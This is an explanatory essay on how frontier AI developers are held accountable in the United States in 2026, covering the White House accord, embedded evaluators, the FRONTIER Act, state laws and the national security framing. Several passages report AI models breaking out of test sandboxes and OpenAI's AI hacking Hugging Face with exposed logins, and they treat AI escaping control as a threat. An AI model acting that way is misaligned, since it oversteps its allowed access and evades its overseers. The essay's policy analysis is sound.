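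Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump said it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models, and suggested that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused them.

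*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter in October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case for excluding Anthropic, is a vice-chair. The accord gives these officials no power to fine anyone, but their administration had already used purchasing and export law against one of the signatories. A company might keep its promises for fear of those powers, but nobody has set out what breach would provoke the government or how a company could defend itself.

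Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warns companies to think carefully before making one and to check that it matches what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that claimed to have an independent auditor when it had none could face a case for deceiving customers or investors. But such a case would punish only the false statement, so a company that hired a lenient auditor and described the arrangement accurately would have broken no law.

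By Bovens's three questions, the accord creates some accountability inside each company, because the board committee gets the facts, can judge them and can dismiss executives. The public has to hope that the committee shares its concerns. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start".

### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

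Two of the signatories went further that autumn. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can insist on narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and weaker rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

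Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have more power, because they work for a regulator that can demand documents and order changes, and the bank cannot remove them. METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation. However, METR can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners' findings are normally confidential. While the invitation lasts, the public may therefore learn more from METR than it would from an examiner.

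Under these arrangements, METR can examine how Anthropic trains and protects its models, but it cannot tell the public what soldiers do with them. To see how an intelligence agency uses Claude on a classified network, an evaluator would need a security clearance and the agency's permission, and Anthropic can grant neither. Anthropic cannot directly see that use either, as Judge Lin found in the Pentagon case.

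### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would make outside checks compulsory. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sponsored it, and the House referred it to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), with the strictest rules for developers that have revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years.

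According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they had done so. They would publish the audit report with redactions and send it to the Commerce Department and the attorney general. Developers of any size would have to report critical safety incidents, such as a theft of model weights. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

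The largest developers would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The verifier would judge whether a company's framework and other precautions were good enough, whereas a compliance audit checks whether the company followed its own framework. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary.

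A verifier that depends on one company's fees has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the verifier had reported the fault, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. Staying silent would therefore put its whole business at risk. The bill would also have Congress's auditors report each year on whether verifiers were still independent of the AI industry.

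The licensing conditions concern independence from industry, with less attention to independence from the government. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who grants and revokes the licences, so an administration that wanted a favoured developer to pass, or a critic to fail, would have some influence over the people judging them.

The standard is also loose. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The definition does not limit which benefits count, so a developer could argue that keeping ahead of China is one of them. There is no agreed way to weigh that benefit against a small chance of disaster.

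Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill the most promising proposal so far. He likes that it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, because the standards can then change with the technology. Critics of an earlier draft objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

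#### Emergency orders

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model or its use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk requires a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day.

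Secretary Lutnick would have found it hard to justify his June letter to Anthropic under these rules. He would have had to explain his reasons and say what would lead him to lift the order, and Congress would have received a copy. Anthropic could have asked for a quick hearing, with the burden of proof on him, and then gone to court. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would probably not have met the threshold if older models could also find the flaws it revealed.

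Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only by issuing an emergency order. But the reason Lutnick gave in June was that a foreign military intelligence service might get the model. A secretary who gave that reason again could argue that the bill did not apply, and go back to using export law.

#### Lawful activity of the government

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". Suppose the Pentagon uses a frontier model to help choose targets, and a foreseeable error could kill a hundred civilians. If the use is lawful, the risk falls outside the definition, and the developer need not address it in its safety framework. The "any lawful use" term in Pentagon contracts also removes the developer's own limits on such use. With both in place, the only restraint would be the law that governs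 the military, which has the gaps Anthropic had objected to.

The exclusion does not cover all government-related work. A model that escaped its developer's control while the company was preparing it for the Pentagon could still count as a catastrophic risk. Unauthorised access to a model's weights is itself a critical safety incident. Developers could redact their public reports on national security grounds, but the verifier would see the full versions.

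### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The Next Web reported in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

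The two bills differ most over who has to go to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary acts first and the developer challenges the order afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until the government has won its case. Anthropic had a good reason to want this, having lost its best product for 18 days in June without a hearing. But in a real emergency, officials would have to prepare evidence, some of it classified, while the model was still running. The 45-day limit on provisional orders addresses much of Anthropic's concern and still lets officials act first.

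The lack of a licence is harder to defend. A developer could choose a lenient evaluator, and no official could strike that evaluator off.

| | Who gets the facts | Who judges | What the penalty is | National security uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company's board, from its own staff and an auditor it hires | The board committee | None in the accord | No exemption among the four commitments |
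| FRONTIER Act | Verifiers, the Commerce Department, the attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in; the public gets redacted reports | Licensed verifiers; the commerce secretary in an emergency, subject to review in court | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk; developers may redact public reports |
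| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators without a licence | A court, before the government can block a model | A court can allow the government to block the model; press accounts leave any fines unclear | Unclear from press accounts |

Neither proposal looked close to becoming law. Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, called consensus "elusive" and that Trump opposed federal legislation. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of a Congress, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Democrats would by then control both chambers, after large gains in the November elections. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to hold hearings, which require no new law, and issue subpoenas on how the Pentagon uses AI, what limits apply, and how its relationships with frontier developers have affected its purchasing.

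### Trump's order against state AI laws

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so states had written their own. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order to stop them. A president cannot repeal state laws, so he told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list risked losing some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override many state AI laws, though not those on child safety or a state's own purchases.

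The Senate had already rejected a similar idea in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

The order justified this partly on security grounds, stating that the United States was in a race with its adversaries for supremacy in AI and that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. In November, Trump had written that China would easily catch up unless America had a single federal standard. OpenAI and Google had asked for relief from state frontier laws in their submissions to the White House that March.

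Much of this argument is about commerce. Complying with fifty sets of rules is expensive, and a single national standard would be cheaper whether or not China had an AI industry. The security argument holds only if state laws slow American developers enough for a rival to gain. A state law that required companies to get approval before training a model might do that. California's law on frontier models mostly requires large companies to write and publish their safety procedures, which several had done before the law existed. It is hard to see how this could make the United States lose its lead.

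Trump's order also offered no replacement for the laws it attacked. The FRONTIER Act would override the same kind of laws, but replace them with federal audits and let state attorneys general help enforce the new rules.

### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year before the White House accord. It took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties falling on developers whose annual revenue is above $500 million. Those developers must:

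- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger
- regularly send that office a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally

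SB 53's duty to report on internal use matters most for unreleased models, because a developer may run a powerful model for months before the public learns much about it. During that time, a public body receives some information about the risks. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 exempts the incident reports and internal risk summaries from California's public records law. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, since a detailed public account of how a model escaped its test environment could help attackers and plaintiffs. The office can pass the reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. From 2027 it must also publish a yearly summary of incidents that does not identify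 the companies.

Developers may redact their public documents to protect national security, but they have to tell readers what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the later FRONTIER Act has almost the same wording. California therefore does not claim to supervise the Pentagon's use of a model. A developer that sells to the Pentagon is still subject to the law, though, and must report if someone steals the weights or the model gets out of control.

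New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act later in December 2025, despite Trump's order. It follows California's law closely after amendments she agreed with legislators, but some of its terms are stricter. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The law applies from January 1, 2027, so officials will be receiving reports in its first months, at about the time the accord's auditors start work.

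Californian law also gives private parties a way to sue. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its AI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke the state's computer fraud law, and argue that it is no defence that the AI acted autonomously. If the case reaches discovery, OpenAI may have to hand over documents that none of the voluntary schemes would require it to disclose.

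### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Anthropic took on further duties when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. American companies that do this must publish a prospectus describing their main risks and any important lawsuits. If the prospectus misstates or omits something significant, investors can sue and the Securities and Exchange Commission can take action. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products, partly because it was unclear which laws applied. According to Reuters, whose report Duball cites, the company also said that its models' growing autonomy could increase the potential for harm.

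Selling to the military does not exempt a company from these disclosure rules. In March 2026 Anthropic's executives told the courts that the Pentagon's designation could reduce the company's revenue that year by billions of dollars. A company must disclose facts such as a threat of that size, and the lawsuits over it, to people buying its shares, even if officials would prefer to discuss them in private. Shareholders are also entitled to know if a government order takes a major product off the market, as happened in June.

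Under the commission's rules, a prospectus may not contain classified information, so Anthropic can warn investors that a government contract is at risk but cannot tell them what an intelligence agency used Claude for. The duty to disclose also protects investors, not the public at large. If an agency used Claude in a way that harmed other people but did not threaten Anthropic's revenue or expose it to a lawsuit, the company might have no reason to mention it.

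## Does the national security framing weaken accountability? The arguments and the studies

Researchers were already warning about the rhetoric of an AI race in 2017, the year Google signed its Project Maven contract. Some critics now argue that national security framing, which presents AI chiefly as a matter of defence and rivalry between states, shields developers from regulation. Defenders reply that it has produced oversight ordinary politics failed to provide, or that it accurately describes a dangerous technology. Others think its main effect is to move power to the executive branch, whether or not developers benefit. Some people hold more than one of these views.

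### From race rhetoric to calls for independent oversight

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) argues that either a real race to develop AI or mere talk of one could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. Talk alone can do this because a government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to start racing too. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) gave defence specialists a similar warning, describing the "AI arms race" as a mistaken view of the risks that also creates new ones. CNAS is a Washington defence think tank, so the criticism did not come only from opponents of military AI.

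The stakes rose when people in Washington began to discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost every mental task. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI. A month later, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepted the main assumptions behind such a race and argued that they make it dangerous. If the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, other states that know this and want to survive have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of so powerful a system would also endanger the country that built it. If the project did succeed, the people running it would gain so much power at home that democratic checks might not hold.

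Katzke and Futerman base their case for cooperation on the view that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each of the two states would most like both to hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. The values below are illustrative, with 4 as a government's best outcome and 1 as its worst.

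| Outcome for one government | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 2 + 2p on average and holding back is worth 1 + 2p, so racing is always better by one point. In the trust dilemma, racing is worth 2 + p and holding back is worth 1 + 3p, so the government does better by holding back whenever p is above one half.

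Secrecy is dangerous in a trust dilemma because each side needs evidence that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman want states to verify each other's restraint. This gives a government a security reason to let outsiders in, but it would not provide public accountability, since Chinese inspectors might learn more than American voters. They expected verification to work partly because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. That difference seems less likely since Anthropic, in 2026, sold the public and its trusted cyber defence partners the same underlying model with different safeguards.

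Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also fear a race but propose to prevent one through deterrence. They argue that rivals can sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres, and that this threat should discourage states from trying. To keep deterrence stable, they too want states to have some knowledge of what happens in one another's data centres.

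Newer work repeats the 2018 warning. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation, though they do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

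Some writers have moved from arguing about whether AI is a strategic asset to asking what should follow if it is. Richards and Arrington published their essay in Just Security in September 2026, after developers disclosed that models had broken out of test environments. Its subtitle pairs those "sandbox breakouts" with "the Case for Independent Oversight". This approach treats a model's strategic value as a reason for outside checks. In the same publication, Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluators would create meaningful oversight, in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*. Karoum (2026) proposed a seven-step plan in *AI Needs an Accountability Architecture*, also in Just Security, because AI was outpacing the institutions meant to govern it.

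### A shield against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri makes the fullest case that national security arguments protect developers from oversight. Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The belief makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down substantially, and the extra speed makes the country safer on balance. Abiri disputes all three. As evidence that leads don't last, Abiri cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months.

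Companies have used the argument against particular rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls Mark Zuckerberg telling the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Two years earlier, he had been courting the Chinese government. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring developers to test powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer also repeats a report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" while asking for billions in government money. One official concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

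Abiri sees a weaker version of the same thing in China. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the blanket licensing requirement in an earlier draft, which observers saw as help for Chinese companies. But the rules kept security assessments and strict content controls.

But the national security framing has often failed to protect AI companies. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed the lighter SB 53 a year later. The Senate overwhelmingly rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, even though the moratorium's supporters had warned that America might otherwise lose to China. Even if the framing protects a company from regulators, it doesn't protect the company from security officials. Anthropic had asked the government to treat powerful AI as a critical national asset, but in 2026 the government excluded the company from defence work and briefly shut down its best product.

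Abiri's point about short leads could also count against regulation. If the American lead is only a few months, a rule that delays developers by a few months could use it all up. How much this matters depends on what a brief lead is worth. If AI spreads through an economy as electricity did, arriving three months late does little harm. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest, three months might decide which country that is, but anyone who believes this also has to answer Katzke and Futerman's argument.

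### Oversight that Congress had not supplied

The first binding federal duty on frontier developers came from a defence law. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require companies training the largest models to give the government their safety test results. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* calls this requirement the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. Congress had passed nothing comparable. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

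Others have used security arguments to call for more permanent oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version of CAISI, arguing that companies' self-reporting is not enough where national security and public safety are at stake. It cites support from the House China committee and bills in both chambers that would establish CAISI by law. A piece published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), opens with concern about national security, then describes how OpenAI's models used exposed logins while breaking into Hugging Face, which it says would have been a felony if a person had done it. Framing a proposal around defence may persuade legislators who would ignore it if it came from a consumer group.

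*Radical Optionality*, a 2026 report, assumes that any transformative technology with military uses will bring some government oversight. If that is right, the practical questions are which officials oversee the technology and what they have to tell everyone else.

Critics answer that security officials look for a narrow range of harms. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that governments are designing rules for hypothetical future systems while laws on workplace protections and algorithmic surveillance fall behind. Britain's renamed AI Security Institute, for example, cut back its work on social harms.

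The oversight can also be weak within its own field. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines a proposed framework that would require developers to submit models to CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Cutting CAISI's staff would therefore weaken the requirement without anyone repealing it.

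### An accurate description of dangerous technology

Hendrycks and his co-authors prefer to compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which has both civilian and military uses. They think the common comparisons to electricity or the printing press hide AI's capacity for mass destruction. In their comparison, AI chips are the equivalent of uranium, a scarce material that a government can count and keep from terrorists. They identify three threats (rival states, terrorists and AI that escapes control) and argue that treating AI as a national security matter is the best way to deal with all of them.

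Events have supported the paper's warnings about the dangers of AI. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and models have since broken into real systems during tests. Schmidt and Wang had also helped to build the case for treating AI as a security matter before they co-wrote the paper. Schmidt chaired the commission that warned Congress about China in 2021. Wang led Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. After Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

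The claim about rivals is harder to support than the claim about danger. Transformer points out that China's main AI plan, AI+, doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence, and focuses on spreading AI through industry. Beijing also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state programme would probably require. But a government might keep such a programme out of its published plans, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build human-level AI. Even so, a dangerous model doesn't prove that another country is racing to build a better one.

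Even if the national security framing describes the danger accurately, it does not settle which institution should oversee AI. Aircraft are dangerous and matter greatly in war, yet American investigators publish their findings on civilian crashes, which helps all airlines prevent similar ones. The rules for testing AI need no more secrecy than a crash report, though some details of the tests do.

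### More power for the executive

Katzke and Futerman object that a race requires a country to develop AI quickly and in secret, which leaves no room for public input. This argument about executive power doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes how leaders could take advantage of the demand for speed and secrecy. They could say that strategy requires exclusive access to the best models and that transparency would slow the country down, and outsiders would find both claims hard to check.

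This explains the American events of 2026 better than the idea of a shield does. Developers won some disputes and lost others. Anthropic lost its defence business, OpenAI limited a release at the government's request, and all the large developers got a voluntary testing scheme and no licensing system. Officials relied throughout on contract terms, purchasing law and export law. These gave them wide discretion, and Congress wrote none of those laws with AI models in mind.

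Defenders of the executive can reply that a president, unlike the head of a developer, is elected. AI Futures Project itself believes that no government oversight would be worse, because at least one company would probably rush to build a superintelligence it could not control. A civilian regulator would also sit within the executive branch and could fail in other ways. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that many groups besides AI companies would try to influence a central regulator, including schools, healthcare providers, lawyers and media companies whose income AI threatens.

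Those are good reasons to be careful about any regulator, but a civilian agency normally has to consult the public on its rules and be ready to defend them in court. Officials held no public consultation on Lutnick's export order or the classified testing threshold. The courts did restrain the administration in part of the Anthropic case, so they can still check some of its power. An executive can also gain power and not use it, as Trump did when he told the signatories of the September accord to police themselves.

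### What the studies can show

To show that security framing weakens accountability, a researcher would have to compare what governments did with what they would have done without that framing. The existing studies mostly examine what companies say, what experts believe or what the public prefers.

Studies of texts are good at showing emphasis. Transformer's article, which draws on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning, and three colleagues, counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House, including at least one in every policy proposal. But Google, whose submission barely mentioned China, also asked the government to override state laws on frontier models. Google did use some race language, referring to a "global AI competition", but it evidently did not need to invoke a Chinese threat to make the request.

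Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, analysed news articles about large international AI events for signs of corporate capture, in which public bodies come to serve the companies they should regulate. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they found 27 established patterns, with methods similar to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News coverage can show that companies used these methods, but it can't show that the rules would otherwise have been stronger, and it misses lobbying that no reporter discovered. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines themes in US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Hearings record legislators' own words, but a theme that comes up often may not have changed anyone's vote.

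*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts about industry influence on American AI policy. The experts mainly worried that companies would leave regulation absent, weak or too focused on certain goals. The table lists each channel of influence with a short explanation and the number of interviews in which it came up.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
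|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying for or against particular measures | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers can learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious companies | 7 |
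| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

Security framing fits best under agenda-setting, the channel experts mentioned most. If policymakers spend a hearing on how to beat China, they have less time to discuss how to audit a developer. But the interviews covered industry influence in general, and the counts show only how many of the 17 experts mentioned each channel. The interviews can help explain how influence might work, but they can't establish how powerful a channel is or how often influence succeeds.

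In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. They randomly gave some respondents a short article, then asked everyone about investing in military AI and cooperating with China. An article urging America to stay ahead of China made little difference. An article warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war reduced support for military investment. Because the articles were assigned at random, the warning probably caused the drop in support. However, the experiment measured opinions immediately after people read a single article, and people who hear about a race for years may respond differently.

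*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a newer experiment in seven countries. It used a conjoint design, in which people judge hypothetical policies whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to support. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was modest for AI in workplaces and policing, and stronger for military AI. One might expect people who had absorbed the idea of an AI race to want national control most of all over weapons. However, the experiment did not expose anyone to race rhetoric, so it cannot show how such rhetoric affects people.

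*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, about military AI. Ipsos ran the survey in January 2026, shortly before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public. The survey also measured trust in major powers and general attitudes to AI, so researchers can see which attitudes go together, but not whether one causes another. Repeating the survey could show whether opinion changed after the dispute, although many other events in AI that year could also have changed it.

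All three surveys sampled the public, but officials and legislators make most of the decisions about AI and security. In a more direct test, researchers would give legislators' staff the same oversight bill, mention China in half of the copies, and compare how many staff in each group recommended it.

### Nationalisation and the Defense Production Act

If a frontier model is a national asset, the government could try to take control of the company that makes it. It might nationalise the company only partly, by buying shares (as the US did with Intel in 2025), putting directors on the board in return for guaranteeing the company's debts, or telling the company what to build. A full takeover would put the staff, the computers and the model weights under state control.

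The Defense Production Act, which officials threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026, gives the president only some of these powers. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who used to work on the technical side of a frontier AI company, notes that governments have mostly used the act for physical goods: steel and ships during the Korean War, aluminium and titanium later, and medical supplies during the Covid pandemic.

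The act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. The Pentagon could probably use it to get Claude before a bank did, but whether it could demand Claude without safeguards is much less clear. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could say that it has never sold a model without refusals, and that its usage policy is one of its regular terms. The Pentagon could answer that it wants the same product with a few restrictions removed. That argument is stronger for a separate filter, which engineers can switch off, than for refusals learned in training, which they could remove only by retraining the model.

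Outright seizure would be harder still. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to avoid a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A president who wanted to take over a developer would therefore probably need a new law or a willing seller.

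jhallard assumes that a determined government would find a legal route, and asks what it would end up with. In the essay's invented scenario, the Pentagon first forces a company to hand over its current model, which rivals overtake within months. It then demands the newest model, and finally a version retrained to stop refusing. Senior researchers leave because they object to the work and can afford to. Investors worry about political interference, so the company struggles to pay for computing power. The government rescues it in return for board seats and more classified work, which divides the staff into those with security clearances and those without. By the end, the government controls a company that has fallen behind.

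This argument is plausible about what researchers can do to an employer they disagree with, as happened at Google in 2018. It looks weaker about investors, who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026, after both the Pentagon's exclusion of the company and the export order. Neither episode came close to a takeover, but investors evidently did not regard a serious conflict with the government as fatal to the company.

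State ownership would address some concerns about accountability. Inspectors general could examine the project, Congress could control its budget, and nobody could claim that a private company was making military decisions. But the same government would then build the models, use them and decide what the public learned about them. State ownership would also remove private developers, which have their own reasons to speak publicly. The public knows much of what it does about the Pentagon's demands because Anthropic could refuse them, publish its reasons and sue.

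### Nuclear secrecy and defence contractors

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* observes that leaving such a powerful technology to private companies departs from how states handled nuclear weapons and space exploration. Defence contractors are another comparison, as private companies that work under close state supervision. The table applies Bovens's three questions to each arrangement and lists the people it serves worst.

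| | American nuclear programme, 1946 to 1974 | Defence contractors | Frontier developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the facts | The Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress | Pentagon auditors and security inspectors | Government testers, company boards, evaluators whom the company invites, and California for some incidents |
| Who judges | The commission and the committee | Contracting officials, and courts if someone sues | Officials and boards, and courts if someone sues |
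| What consequences follow | Congress can change the law or the budget | Repayment, fines or exclusion from contracts | Exclusion from contracts, export restrictions or state fines |
| Whom it serves worst | People whom tests and experiments harmed | People whom the product injures | People whom secret government uses harm |

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. This secrecy was stricter than any that applies to AI models, but the Act also required the civilian commission it put in charge of the programme to keep a special joint committee of Congress fully informed. Legislators therefore had a right to the facts, whereas Senator Budd learned of a change involving CAISI from a newspaper. Trump's 2026 orders on AI also use classification but include no similar duty to inform Congress.

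The nuclear system still failed people outside it. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission memorandum told officials to withhold documents about experiments on humans that might turn public opinion or lead to lawsuits. That had nothing to do with keeping the bomb from the Soviet Union, and Americans did not learn the full extent of the experiments until the 1990s. The commission also promoted nuclear power while regulating its safety, until Congress split those jobs in 1974. The NSA has a comparable conflict of interest because it both evaluates and uses frontier models.

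Secrecy about AI could do wider harm than secrecy about nuclear weapons. Few people outside the state needed to know how reliable a nuclear weapon was, because hardly anyone there had a use for one. But hospitals, schools and software companies use frontier models every day, and a fault that government testers find may affect all of them.

Supervision of defence contractors is strong where public money is at stake. Auditors can check their costs, and under the False Claims Act an employee who discovers fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. But the government is both the main overseer and the customer, and it mostly protects its own money, secrets and supplies. An auditor checking whether the Pentagon paid a fair price for a model has no reason to check whether the model identified the wrong house as a target.

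Courts also give contractors some protection from lawsuits by people their products injure. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash sued the manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about but the government did not. An AI developer would struggle to use this defence for an ordinary commercial model, which it designed long before the Pentagon bought it. The defence would be more likely to succeed for a custom version that the Pentagon specified in detail, and outsiders know least about those versions.

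An overseer without a stake in the purchase would help with both problems. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, comparing them to the outside institutions that other high-stakes industries rely on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests pairing a body like RAND, which has long done classified research, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. The civil liberties group could ask about harms that a military customer might overlook. Its staff would need security clearances to examine government uses. They would also need a legal right to take their findings to Congress, because officials could otherwise classify whatever they found.
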